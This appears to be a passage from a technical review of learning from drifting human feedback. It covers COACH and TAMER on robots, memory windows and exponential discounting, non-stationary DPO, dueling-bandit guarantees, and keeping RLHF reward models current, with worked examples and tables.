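On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues set the assumed delay d to 6 decisions, about 0.2 seconds. The trainer could press buttons worth +1, −1 or +4. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, which halves the credit for about every 0.45 seconds further back an action lies. If the trainer takes 0.6 seconds to respond, the intended action is 12 decisions further back than d allows for, but it still gets 0.95¹² = 54 percent of the credit. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, which gives an action from two minutes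 earlier about 70 percent of the credit, so the trainer can reward a long sequence with one press.

### A test with simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on a grid of 8 by 5 cells. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the same edge without crossing the six cells between them. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback:

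- Task reward: +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise.
- Action feedback: the same, plus +1 for each move that matched an optimal route.
- Advantage feedback: the exact advantage of each move, given the learner's current policy.

Each combination ran 99 times, with a limit of 1,000 steps per attempt.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Learned the route | Sometimes failed to learn | Performed poorly |
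| Action feedback | Performed poorly | Performed slightly better than COACH | Performed well |
| Advantage | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Performed best |

COACH failed with the task reward because this version had no eligibility trace (λ = 0), so the +5 at the goal could reinforce only the final step. With λ = 0.9, COACH learned to behave reasonably, but more slowly than Q-learning.

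Q-learning had the opposite problem with action feedback. It adds up future feedback, so an agent beside the goal can keep gaining points by stepping away for 0 and back for +1. With the test's discount factor of 0.99, doing this for ever is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50 points, while finishing earns about 5.

The result for TAMER under advantage feedback is hard to interpret because the published update may contain a misprint. As printed, the update changes TAMER's prediction by the step size times the feedback, without first subtracting the current prediction from the feedback. If the program ran this way, it kept a running total that mild praise could only raise, so its failures had a different cause from the TurtleBot's. If the missing term is only a misprint, the 29 percent figure describes TAMER.

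*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later tested Q-learning and the 2008 version of TAMER, with the prediction error, on a 10 by 10 grid. TAMER again had difficulty with advantage feedback, but Q-learning handled it well. Each learner had only ten runs, so the test could have missed a failure rate like the earlier 14 percent. The paper leaves open whether Q-learning copes with advantage feedback in general and suggests that gradually reducing its step size might help.

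Both tests used simulated trainers that knew the learner's policy exactly. The results show how COACH performs when its assumption about feedback is true, but not whether people's feedback satisfies that assumption.

### Five behaviours on a robot

The TurtleBot provided a test with a real person. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours with COACH, using the same settings for all of them:

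- approach a pink ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- go to the cylinder

Each took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. The robot chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds, using image features the researchers designed to pick out the colours of the two objects.

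The trainer taught the last behaviour by luring, a method from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then pressed +4. The robot learned to go to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. Luring failed with TAMER because TAMER can't apply a reward to a long sequence of past actions.

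These results show that COACH can work on a physical robot, but they are weak evidence that it works better than TAMER with other trainers. The only trainer had helped design COACH and deliberately gave the kind of feedback it was built to use. The paper describes the outcomes but gives no counts from repeated trials.

### Deep COACH

The 2017 robot relied on features designed for its two objects. Arumugam and colleagues replaced them with a neural network that learned from Minecraft images. Before anyone gave feedback, they trained part of the network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the game. Feedback then changed only the later layers, which turned the compressed image into a choice of action.

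Two of the researchers trained the agent on two tasks, each with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. In the first, it had to find a gold block in the middle of a room. Over five trials, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block consistently within a few attempts, while the simpler COACH failed. In the second, the agent had to walk clockwise around the edge of the room. Over three trials, Deep COACH learned to do this, while Deep TAMER kept stopping. The researchers left a study with ordinary users to future work.

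Simple COACH sometimes repeated one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. The softmax formula suggests that this happened because punishing an action has little effect when the agent almost always takes it. If the probability of an action is 0.999, punishing it by one point lowers its preference by only α × (1 − 0.999), a thousandth of the step size α. Deep COACH adds a constant push towards more equal probabilities, so a few pieces of feedback can change which action is most likely.

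Arumugam and colleagues also made the agent always take its most probable action, because trainers found it hard to judge an agent that kept switching, though they acknowledge that the theory requires it to choose at random. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, its average result there is that action's result, so the action's advantage is zero. A trainer who reported exact advantages would therefore give this agent only zeros, and it would learn nothing. Deep COACH learned because its trainers didn't report exact advantages. Early in training, most of their feedback was negative and discouraged wrong moves, even when those were the agent's usual moves.

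The virtual dog's trainers did the same when they scolded it for its usual detour. Such feedback gives a learner information that the exact advantage would leave out.

### Discounting and E-COACH

In many tasks, early rewards count for more than late ones, but COACH's update doesn't include the discount factor γ. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* gives the example of an agent that can go left for 4 points and then 10, or right for 10 points and then nothing. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. According to the paper, COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and can choose left when it should choose right.

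In this example, setting λ equal to γ would solve the problem, because the trace would then shrink the later reward by the right amount. The paper objects more broadly that λ can't reproduce discounting's other effect, which is to give less weight to states the agent reaches later. This matters when states share parameters and improving the policy in one state makes it worse in another. If each state had its own parameters, the agent could still learn the best action in every state.

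The paper's alternative, E-COACH, divides training into episodes. It clears the trace at the start of each one, doesn't shrink the trace afterwards and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. The proofs of convergence cover three kinds of consistent feedback:

- When the trainer reports the task's immediate reward, the average update matches REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. The policy approaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero.
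- When the trainer reports the advantage, the trace also credits earlier actions with later advantages. These average zero, so they add noise without changing the average direction.
- When the trainer gives 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other, the agent earns the most by always taking the intended action.

The last argument sums an endless series of ones, but if the task ends at the goal, an agent could earn more by stepping back and forth beside it, as the 2017 calculation for Q-learning showed. Neither E-COACH nor Q-learning did this in the paper's own grid test, so whether it happens depends on details such as the discount factor.

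The paper doesn't settle whether the original COACH needs replacing. Its abstract lists advantage feedback among the kinds under which COACH can be suboptimal, but according to its analysis, COACH should converge with such feedback. E-COACH suits tasks with a clear beginning, because it gives less weight to feedback that comes later in an episode. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 33 milliseconds, feedback given ten seconds into an episode would count only 5 percent as much as feedback at the start. That makes little sense for a robot that trains continuously.

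### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Another group of methods uses the trainer's feedback to infer the correct action. MacGlashan and colleagues describe two of them, Policy Shaping (Griffith et al., 2013) and SABL (Loftin et al., 2015). Both treat feedback as uncertain evidence about the policy the trainer wants. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that Policy Shaping treats praise and blame as labels for actions and combines them with what the agent learns on its own.

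A simple version of the idea uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the trainer labels an action correctly 90 percent of the time, errors are independent, and the agent starts with even odds that the action is right. Each "right" multiplies those odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each "wrong" divides them by 9. Two "rights" and one "wrong" leave odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 percent.

This learner ignores how strong the praise is, so fading praise can't make it abandon a good action. A change from praise to blame causes more trouble. Suppose the trainer in the three-action example reported only the sign of the advantage. Over 100 early moves, the trainer would label the middle and best actions "right" about five times each, so the learner couldn't tell which was better. Over 100 late moves, the trainer would label the middle action "wrong" about five times and the best action "right" about 90 times,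 and the learner could then tell them apart. But if the trainer had labelled the middle action "right" 50 times earlier, the learner would need 50 "wrongs" to cancel them.

SABL also estimates how often a trainer gives praise or blame, so it can learn from silence. Suppose a trainer praises 80 percent of correct actions and says nothing about the rest, but scolds 10 percent of mistakes. Silence then follows 20 percent of correct actions and 90 percent of mistakes, so each silence divides the odds that the action was correct by 4.5. Learning from silence this way is useful while the trainer's habits stay the same. If a satisfied trainer gradually stops praising, a learner that relies on the old rates will treat the silence as disapproval, whereas COACH would not change the policy in response to silence.

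MacGlashan and colleagues did not test COACH against either method. Methods like these suit trainers who judge every action by the same standard, and they can combine many unreliable labels. COACH is better suited to trainers who praise steps towards the right behaviour and later punish those same steps.

### Which departures from the advantage matter

Real trainers don't report exact advantages, so it matters which departures from them mislead COACH. The next table applies the softmax formula to the late stage of the three-action example, where the exact advantages are −9.25, −4.25 and +0.75.

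| How the trainer scores | Push on worst | Push on middle | Push on best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports exact advantages | −0.46 | −0.21 | +0.68 |
| Adds 8.5 points to every score | −0.46 | −0.21 | +0.68 |
| Scores half of the moves, at random | −0.23 | −0.11 | +0.34 |
| Says nothing when the score is below one point | −0.43 | −0.18 | +0.61 |
| Reports only +1 or −1 | −0.09 | −0.09 | +0.18 |
| Praises but never punishes | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
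| Adds 10 points to the middle action only | −0.49 | +0.26 | +0.23 |

Adding the same constant to all feedback in a state doesn't change the average update, although a large constant makes individual updates noisier. Random gaps in the feedback slow learning without changing its direction. The trainer who never punishes still teaches the right action, but only about a tenth as fast. Only the last trainer teaches the wrong action, because a bonus for a single action changes how the actions rank.

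This answers part of the objection that trainers have to guess the agent's policy. The second row describes a trainer who hasn't noticed any progress and still judges the agent against its early average of 0.75 points. This error shifts every score by 8.5, which does no harm.

In longer tasks a wrong guess can be worse, because an action's value depends on what the agent does next. A trainer who hasn't noticed that a robot can now balance will keep punishing the shortcut across the ice. The opposite mistake is to judge each action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. The trainers who praised a bad dog's first step onto a better route may have made this mistake. Such scores encourage the right final behaviour, but they could send the robot onto the ice before it can balance.

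A constant offset is harmless only under certain conditions. It can do harm with eligibility traces, for example, because an offset on a later action also changes the credit for earlier ones. Suppose a kind trainer gives +0.4 for every step, λ is 0.95 and the program clears the trace when the task ends. An action followed by a long walk gets up to 0.4 / (1 − 0.95) = 8 points of credit, while the step that finishes the task gets 0.4. This favours walking over finishing the task. A shorter trace reduces the problem but also gives less credit to the early steps of a long manoeuvre.

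The version of COACH used on the TurtleBot may be another exception. It changed action preferences directly, without using the gradient of the whole policy. If each action has its own preference, the expected push on that preference is the action's probability times its feedback, with no average subtracted. With exact advantages, this gives the same result as before. But if a strict trainer scored every action 10 points lower late in training, the push would be 0.90 × −9.25 = −8.3 on the best action and −0.7 on the middle one. The agent would become less likely to choose the best action because it took that action most often. Subtracting a running average of the trainer's recent scores in similar situations should reduce this problem.

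### Signals from sources other than people

Some computer-generated rewards also depend on what the learner can already do. An agent exploring a game might earn a bonus of 1 / √n for its nth visit to a room, so the bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Bahrpeyma connects such rewards to COACH in a review of dynamic reward shaping. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to those of the task, and dynamic shaping changes the rule for the extra rewards during training.

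Bahrpeyma's review groups methods by what they change. TAMER replaces the task's reward with predicted human feedback, while COACH leaves the reward unchanged and uses feedback to change the policy. Bahrpeyma then extends the argument from human feedback to any signal that depends on the learner's current ability, including novelty bonuses and rewards based on the learner's own value estimates, and argues that such signals are closer to advantages than to fixed rewards.

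A novelty bonus shrinks with experience, as praise does, but unlike an advantage, it never becomes negative and doesn't average zero. It also reflects how familiar a place is, which may have little to do with whether going there was a good choice. Using it as an advantage could therefore teach an agent to wander. Bahrpeyma leaves open whether treating such signals as ordinary rewards makes learning unstable.

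The review recommends treating live human feedback as advice about the policy, with an influence that fades over time, rather than modelling it as a reward. Fading works if the task also has its own reward. The trainer was the TurtleBot's only source of instruction, so letting the trainer's influence fade would have prevented later corrections.

### Reusing old feedback

COACH uses each piece of feedback once, so its updates reflect the trainer's recent judgements, but the trainer must give a lot of feedback. Deep COACH stores feedback and replays it, weighting each piece by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability when the feedback was given. Replaying old praise can reinforce an action that the trainer now punishes.

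In the three-action example, this does less harm than one might expect, because every action's score is 8.5 points higher early in training than late. If the agent chose its early actions at random and recorded their true probabilities, replaying that feedback late in training gives the correct update on average. The outdated praise for the middle action has no lasting effect, because the best action's outdated score is even higher.

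The average can still be unreliable in a small sample. The best action's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.90, so each early score for it counts 18 times. If 100 early moves include the best action three times instead of the expected five, the error is large.

Deep COACH also doesn't meet the conditions for this cancellation. Its agent always takes the most probable action, so the recorded probabilities aren't the ones with which it chose its actions. Its trainers gave only +1 or −1, and a change of sign isn't a constant offset. Suppose a trainer's early signs for the three actions were −1, +1 and +1. Replaying them with the late policy pushes the middle action's preference up by 0.005, while fresh signs of −1, −1 and +1 would push it down by 0.09. In a longer task the ranking may also have changed, and the ratio can't correct for that either.

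Late in the patrol task, the Deep COACH agent sometimes cut across the room, but it almost always recovered within a few updates. Arumugam and colleagues attributed the lapses to forgetting after a few updates from stored experience. Outdated feedback may also have contributed, but they did not test that separately.

Bahrpeyma's review points out that stored rewards can give the learner a moving target even when a program recorded each one exactly as it was given, because a batch of old experiences mixes rewards from many stages of training. The review suggests changing the reward only at set intervals and emptying or reweighting the store each time, but it found no controlled study that compares these options.

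## How much old feedback to keep

Old feedback may no longer match what the trainer wants, but single judgements are noisy, so a learner that uses only the newest ones will fit the noise. The best amount to keep depends on how fast the trainer's standard changes, how noisy the judgements are and how many of them arrive.

### Windows, weights and restarts

A sliding window keeps the newest w batches of feedback, weights them equally and drops the rest. Exponential weighting keeps everything, but multiplies a batch's weight by a number γ between 0 and 1 each time a newer batch arrives. With γ = 0.6, the second-newest batch counts 60 percent as much as the newest, and the one before that 36 percent. Here γ discounts the past, whereas in reinforcement learning it usually discounts the future. With change detection, the learner keeps all its feedback until a test shows that new judgements no longer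 fit the old ones, then restarts with only the feedback since the change.

Suppose a trainer's standard changes suddenly after 40 stable batches, and a detector detects the change once it has two new batches. The table gives the share of each learner's estimate that still comes from feedback given under the old standard.

| New batches since the jump | Window of 4 | Weights with γ = 0.6 | Restart |
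|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 98% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Restarts suit large, rare jumps, such as a new guideline. The learner can keep a long history of feedback while the standard is stable and discard it when the standard changes. Restarts work poorly for gradual drift because each step is too small to detect. If each batch holds 25 scores with a standard deviation of 1, the batch average has a standard error of 0.2. A jump of 0.5 is then 2.5 standard errors, but a step of 0.05 is a quarter of one. False alarms also throw away useful feedback, since a learner that restarts needlessly after 40 good batches keeps only the newest one or two. Windows and exponential weights don't rely on detecting a change, so they are safer when the standard drifts gradually.

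### Calculating the memory length

For steady drift, a short calculation gives the best window. Suppose the standard moves by d per batch, each label has noise with standard deviation s, and each batch has n labels. The last w batches are on average (w − 1)/2 batches old, so their average lags behind the current standard by d(w − 1)/2. The noise in that average has variance s²/(nw). The expected squared error is therefore about:

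(d(w − 1)/2)² + s²/(nw)

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The table uses s = 1 and n = 25.

| Window w | No drift | d = 0.05 | d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0206 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.0133 | 0.0158 | 0.0233 |
| 4 | 0.0100 | 0.0156 | 0.0325 |
| 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0180 | 0.0480 |
| 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0546 | 0.2065 |

With a drift of 0.05, the best window is four batches, though three is almost as good. If the drift doubles, the best window shrinks to two. With no drift, the learner should keep all the feedback. A window one batch longer or shorter than the best does only slightly worse, but at a drift of 0.05, a window of ten does worse than the newest batch alone.

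Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best window for any values:

w²(w − 1) = 2s² / (nd²)

The best window is longer when labels are noisier and shorter when each batch has more labels. For long windows, w grows roughly as the cube root of the right-hand side, so doubling the drift shortens the best window by about 37 percent.

Exponential weights lead to the same trade-off. Under steady drift and with a long history, weights with γ = (w − 1)/(w + 1) have exactly the same squared error as a window of w batches, so γ = 0.6 matches a window of four. The two methods differ only when the standard moves unevenly. After a jump, the exponentially weighted estimate moves toward the new standard faster at first but takes longer to lose the remaining influence of the old one, as the first table shows.

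In practice, a team doesn't know d, but it can test different memory lengths on its own records. It fits the model to feedback up to last week using several windows or discounts, then checks which version best predicts this week's judgements. Repeating this for many past weeks keeps one unusual week from deciding the result.

### Discounting old preferences in a language model

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies exponential weights to the comparisons used to train language models. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a reward r and people prefer answer a to answer a′ with probability σ(r(a) − r(a′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If two answers have equal rewards, people choose each half the time, and if one has a reward 1 point higher, they choose it 73 percent of the time.

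Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It takes an answer's reward to be how much more likely the model makes that answer than a fixed reference model does. For a prompt x where a rater preferred a to a′, the difference in reward is:

h = τ log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] − τ log[π(a′|x) / π_ref(a′|x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and τ controls how closely training holds one to the other. DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(h) over all comparisons. Son and colleagues' version, non-stationary DPO, also uses the time step tᵢ at which a rater made each comparison:

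loss = Σᵢ −γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(hᵢ)

T is the current step, so the newest comparisons, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. Training on each comparison makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The change is larger if the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly and smaller if the comparison is old.

Suppose raters preferred answer A to answer B for 80 time steps and B to A for the latest 20, with equally many comparisons at every step. Ordinary DPO would learn that people choose A 80 percent of the time. With γ = 0.95, the older comparisons have a total weight of 7.1 steps and the recent ones 12.8, so the model would learn that people choose B about 64 percent of the time. This ranks the answers correctly, but the estimate is still far below the current rate of 100 percent.

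Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. In one data set, two automated reward models labelled pairs of answers, one before a change point and the other after it. In another, the labels first favoured helpfulness and later safety. When most labels had reversed shortly before the present, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO at predicting current preferences. A third data set used surveys from several countries and moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. On this data set, non-stationary DPO was right more than 60 percent of the time, while the methods that ignored time were right about 55 percent of the time. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn the trend itself, made no meaningful difference.

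All of this drift was simulated. The survey answers came from real people, but no country's opinions changed. The tests also measured how well a model ranked pairs of existing answers, not how well people liked the answers it wrote. For the change from helpfulness to safety, the researchers set γ by a formula that contains the date of the change, which a team would rarely know. Not knowing the date may not matter much, because in a small simulation without a language model, accuracy stayed above 80 percent for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Sliding windows were more sensitive to their length and did best when they covered exactly the period since preferences had settled.

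Without drift, non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO, and Son and colleagues conclude that using it does no harm when drift is small. That probably depends on how much data there is. Weighting 100 time steps with γ = 0.95 leaves about as much noise as averaging 39 steps equally. A team with 10,000 comparisons, as in the reward-model test, can do without the equivalent of 6,000, but a team with 300 may not be able to do without the same share.

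The paper also proves a guarantee for a simpler class of models, whose preferences depend linearly on d features. The guarantee assumes that the total drift is at most a known amount B, that every time step has enough data, and that the reference model gives some probability to all the relevant kinds of answer. The best discount is then γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), and the bound on the expected loss of reward is proportional to B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving that bound at the same total drift takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas it takes only four times as many under standard guarantees for fixed preferences.

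### What the theory of dueling bandits guarantees

Non-stationary DPO learns from a finished data set. A system that learns while people use it has the added problem that it gets no feedback on options it has stopped showing. Theorists study this as a dueling bandit, in which the learner shows a person two of K options in each of T rounds and the person picks one. Most of this theory assumes that each round has a Condorcet winner, an option that would beat each of the others with probability greater than one half.

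If the current winner beats an option 80 percent of the time, the regret for showing that option is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Dynamic regret averages this over the two options shown in each round and adds up the averages, always using the winner in that round. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) show in *ANACONDA* why the comparison has to change with the winner. Suppose everyone prefers option 1 for the first half of T rounds and option 2 for the second half. A learner that always shows option 1 has no total regret against either fixed option, since any gains and losses cancel. Its dynamic regret is T/4, because it loses 0.5 in every round of the second half.

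If the winner could change unpredictably in every round, no learner could do well, so the guarantees depend on the amount of change. Kleine Buening and Saha prove that their algorithm's dynamic regret grows no faster than K√(ST), apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of times the winner changes. The bound on average regret per round therefore halves if the same number of changes is spread over four times as many rounds, but it doesn't fall in a longer run if changes keep coming at the same rate.

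Earlier guarantees depended on the total number of changes in preferences, including reversals between two options that nobody likes best. They also required the learner to know the amount of change in advance, which the newer guarantee does not. For gradual drift, the total size V of the changes is a better measure than their number, since many tiny shifts may add up to little. The corresponding regret bounds grow as V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds.

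The algorithm works by elimination and restart:

1. Start with all K options in a "good" set and show random pairs.
2. Remove an option from the set once it has clearly lost too much to some other option over any stretch of rounds.
3. At random times, bring removed options back for a trial, with long trials rarer than short ones.
4. When the good set is empty, put every option back and start again.

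TAMER has nothing like the trials in the third step, which is why its outdated scores can last so long.

These bounds describe how regret grows, but they are far too loose to predict how large it will be. With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and four changes of winner, the full bound of log³(T) × K × √((S + 1)T) is about 1.7 million, even if its unstated constant is only 1, while the largest possible regret is 5,000. With the same number of options and changes, the bound would fall below the largest possible regret only at nearly a trillion rounds.

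In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) asked whether a learner can ignore changes of winner that don't matter. They count a shift as significant only when every option has built up substantial regret. They found that no algorithm can do this in general. In their counterexample, preferences among three options switch at random between two patterns. One option is always nearly as good as the winner, but every comparison comes out like a coin toss, so the learner can't tell which option that is. Its regret over T rounds can be T/8 or more, even though no significant shift occurs.

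The goal is achievable if the options have a consistent order and the gaps between them behave roughly like distances. Many models that give each option a single reward, including Bradley–Terry, meet these conditions. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) later gave a bound under a different condition. That bound remains useful even if the winner changes every round, as long as most of the changes hardly affect performance.

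### Forgetting only what has changed

With windows, weights and restarts, a learner forgets everything at the same rate. But someone who switches from wanting short answers to wanting detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a learner designed to forget only what is out of date. The learner chooses which of several language models' answers to show a user, and the user rates only that answer.

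For each answer, the learner predicts a rating and calculates how uncertain the prediction is, based on how many similar cases it has seen. Each new rating reduces the uncertainty for similar cases. In an ordinary learner of this kind, the uncertainty never grows back, so it stops exploring where it once had good evidence. PEARL compares each prediction error with the user's recent average error. If the new error is larger, it raises the uncertainty again for that kind of answer only, by an amount proportional to the squared error, and never above the starting level. It then chooses the answer with the highest value of:

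predicted rating + constant × the user's average error × uncertainty

When the system is predicting well, it shows the answer it expects the user to like best. After a run of wrong predictions, it tries answers it is unsure about.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people of answers from 21 language models. They trained every learner on the original ratings and then inverted the ratings of half the users, so that each person's favourite answer became their least favourite. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

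| Method | Average rating after half the users changed |
|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 0.875 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL without regrowing uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Updating the model, no exploration | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No updating | 0.541 |

When nothing changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the learner without exploration 0.684, a difference that could be chance.

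The PEARL test used real people's ratings but created artificial drift by inverting every rating from half of the users, which is a poor match for the problem PEARL was meant to solve. Inverting all of a user's ratings changes every preference at once, including any preference for accuracy. The change was partial only because the other half of the users stayed the same. The test is therefore better evidence for forgetting by user than for forgetting one of a user's preferences and keeping the rest. The newest error also makes up 70 percent of PEARL's average error, so the learner can respond quickly to a real change but can react just as strongly to one careless rating.

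### Inferring the standard from recent examples

A learner can also avoid refitting. Large language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in their input without changing their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained models to predict a person's next choice from a handful of that person's comparisons. If the person's standard changes, newer examples can replace the old ones. Someone still has to decide how many examples to include and how far back to go.

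The researchers found that comparisons alone leave an error that more examples don't remove. A choice shows which answer someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it. In the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the reward gap between two answers from 4 points to 8 only raises how often people choose the higher-reward answer from 98.2 percent to 99.97 percent.

Response times help to separate the two cases. Sun and colleagues used a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The model implies:

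difference in reward = average choice / (2 × average response time)

with choices coded as +1 or −1. For differences of 4 and 8 points, the average choice is 0.96 and 1.00, but the average time falls from 0.12 to 0.06 units.

In a simulation with new people whose preferences differed from those in training, adding response times raised a small GPT-2 model's accuracy from 69 to 88 percent. On data from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, accuracy rose from 63 to 71 percent with 16 examples from each new group of people.

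These tests measured adaptation to new people, not to changes in one person's preferences over time. The proof that comparisons are not enough covers only a simplified one-layer model, although GPT-2 showed the same weakness. Response times could mislead a learner when feedback drifts. If tired raters hurry, the formula would count their quick answers as strong preferences.

### When forgetting makes things worse

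If a change in feedback is only noise, forgetting old feedback makes the learner follow the noise. With the numbers used above and no drift, averaging the last four batches gives ten times the squared error of averaging the last 40. Keswani and colleagues, who measured the same people repeatedly, argue that AI systems should adapt to changes that come from reflection but not to those that come from tiredness or lapses of attention. They also found that people who took longer over the repeated kidney decisions gave less stable answers, even after accounting for each decision's difficulty. This fits the idea that slow choices reflect weak preferences, and suggests reducing the weight of slow judgements before reducing the weight of old ones.

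Keswani and colleagues found that some participants' early answers became less predictive of their later ones, which is the best sign from real people that recency weighting could help. But their study did not compare ways of weighting old answers, and none of the tests of forgetting described here used people whose own preferences had changed.

The newest judgement is also not always the best informed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that raters usually judge an answer on the spot, before they can see how its advice turns out. A user who follows a language model's advice on a tenancy dispute may think better or worse of it a month later. A learner that discounts feedback by age should therefore use the date of the judgement, not the date of the answer, or it will treat the better-informed judgement as old.

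A short window is most likely to lose rare judgements. Suppose one label in 50 concerns dangerous requests. A window of four batches with 25 labels each will contain two such labels on average, and 13 percent of the time it will contain none. At half a label per batch, with the same noise and a drift of 0.05, the formula for the best window gives 12 batches for these labels instead of four, so a single memory length is wrong here. If the standard for dangerous requests doesn't change, the learner should keep every label about them.

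Discounting favours recent labels whatever they are about. Son and colleagues' test moved from helpfulness to safety, but if a year of careful safety labels came before a few months of labels that rewarded only helpfulness, the same method would favour the helpfulness labels. A team can protect old safety judgements by giving them full weight until raters have judged the same cases again. It can also keep a set of old comparisons out of training and check each one after every update, since an average over the whole set could hide the loss of a small group. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) uses this kind of check to study whether training on one preference after another erodes earlier preferences evenly or in particular groups of examples.

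Forgetting old feedback is also a mistake when trainers judge an agent relative to its current behaviour. In the three-action example, the early scores seem out of date by the end of training only because the baseline has moved. A learner that estimates a separate baseline for each stage of training can compare actions within each stage and combine the results.

Late in training, the learner takes the best action in about 90 of 100 moves and the middle action in only five. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated difference between the two actions has a standard error of 0.46. Adding 100 early moves, with about five scores for each of these actions, reduces it to 0.37. A learner that discarded the early scores because of their age would lose this extra precision.

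In a longer task, the ranking can change as well. Once the robot can balance, the old scores for the shortcut across the ice are out of date because its skill has changed, not because time has passed. If the team records which version of the policy each score refers to, it can drop the shortcut scores from before the robot could balance and keep equally old scores for actions whose results have stayed the same.

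## Keeping reward models for language models current

Giving old comparisons less weight helps only if a team has newer ones to replace them. The team has to decide which answers people should judge again and how to combine the new comparisons with thousands of old ones in a single reward model.

### Where the pipeline assumes a fixed standard

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant in three steps:

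1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. The team trains a reward model to give the chosen answer a higher score.
3. The language model answers many requests, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

The third step also includes a penalty for straying from the starting model:

total reward = reward model's score − λ × distance from the starting model

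The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

This procedure assumes a fixed standard in two places. The second step fits one reward function to all the comparisons, regardless of when people made them. The third step uses the reward model in place of the raters, even if the raters have since changed.

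Collecting new comparisons in rounds solves only part of the problem. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes such rounds mathematically. In round t, two current policies answer a request, and a judge P* prefers one answer with a probability that depends on the request and the two answers. Only the policies have a subscript t, so the theory assumes that the judge stays the same across rounds.

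### What a comparison cancels

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which non-stationary DPO also uses, the probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their rewards: P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Suppose a rater values answer A at 8 points and answer B at 7. A leads by one point, so the rater prefers it with probability 0.73. Later the rater becomes stricter and marks everything two points lower. The absolute scores fall to 6 and 5, but A still leads by one point, so the probability is still 0.73. Strictness that varies by topic also cancels out, because both answers respond to the same request.

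Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward model's scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, so they rescaled the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. The spread matters, unlike the zero point. If a new reward model doubles every gap between answers' scores and the team leaves λ unchanged, the penalty for straying counts half as much as before.

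Careless rating shrinks the differences between the rewards that the model infers. If the rater in the example guesses half the time, the chance that they choose A falls to 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.62. The reward model would still put A ahead, but by 0.47 points instead of one.

A change in what the rater values doesn't cancel. Suppose A scores 8 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, while B scores 5 and 8. At first the rater gives the two criteria equal weight, but later cares mostly about accuracy:

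| Weight on accuracy / warmth | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.80 |

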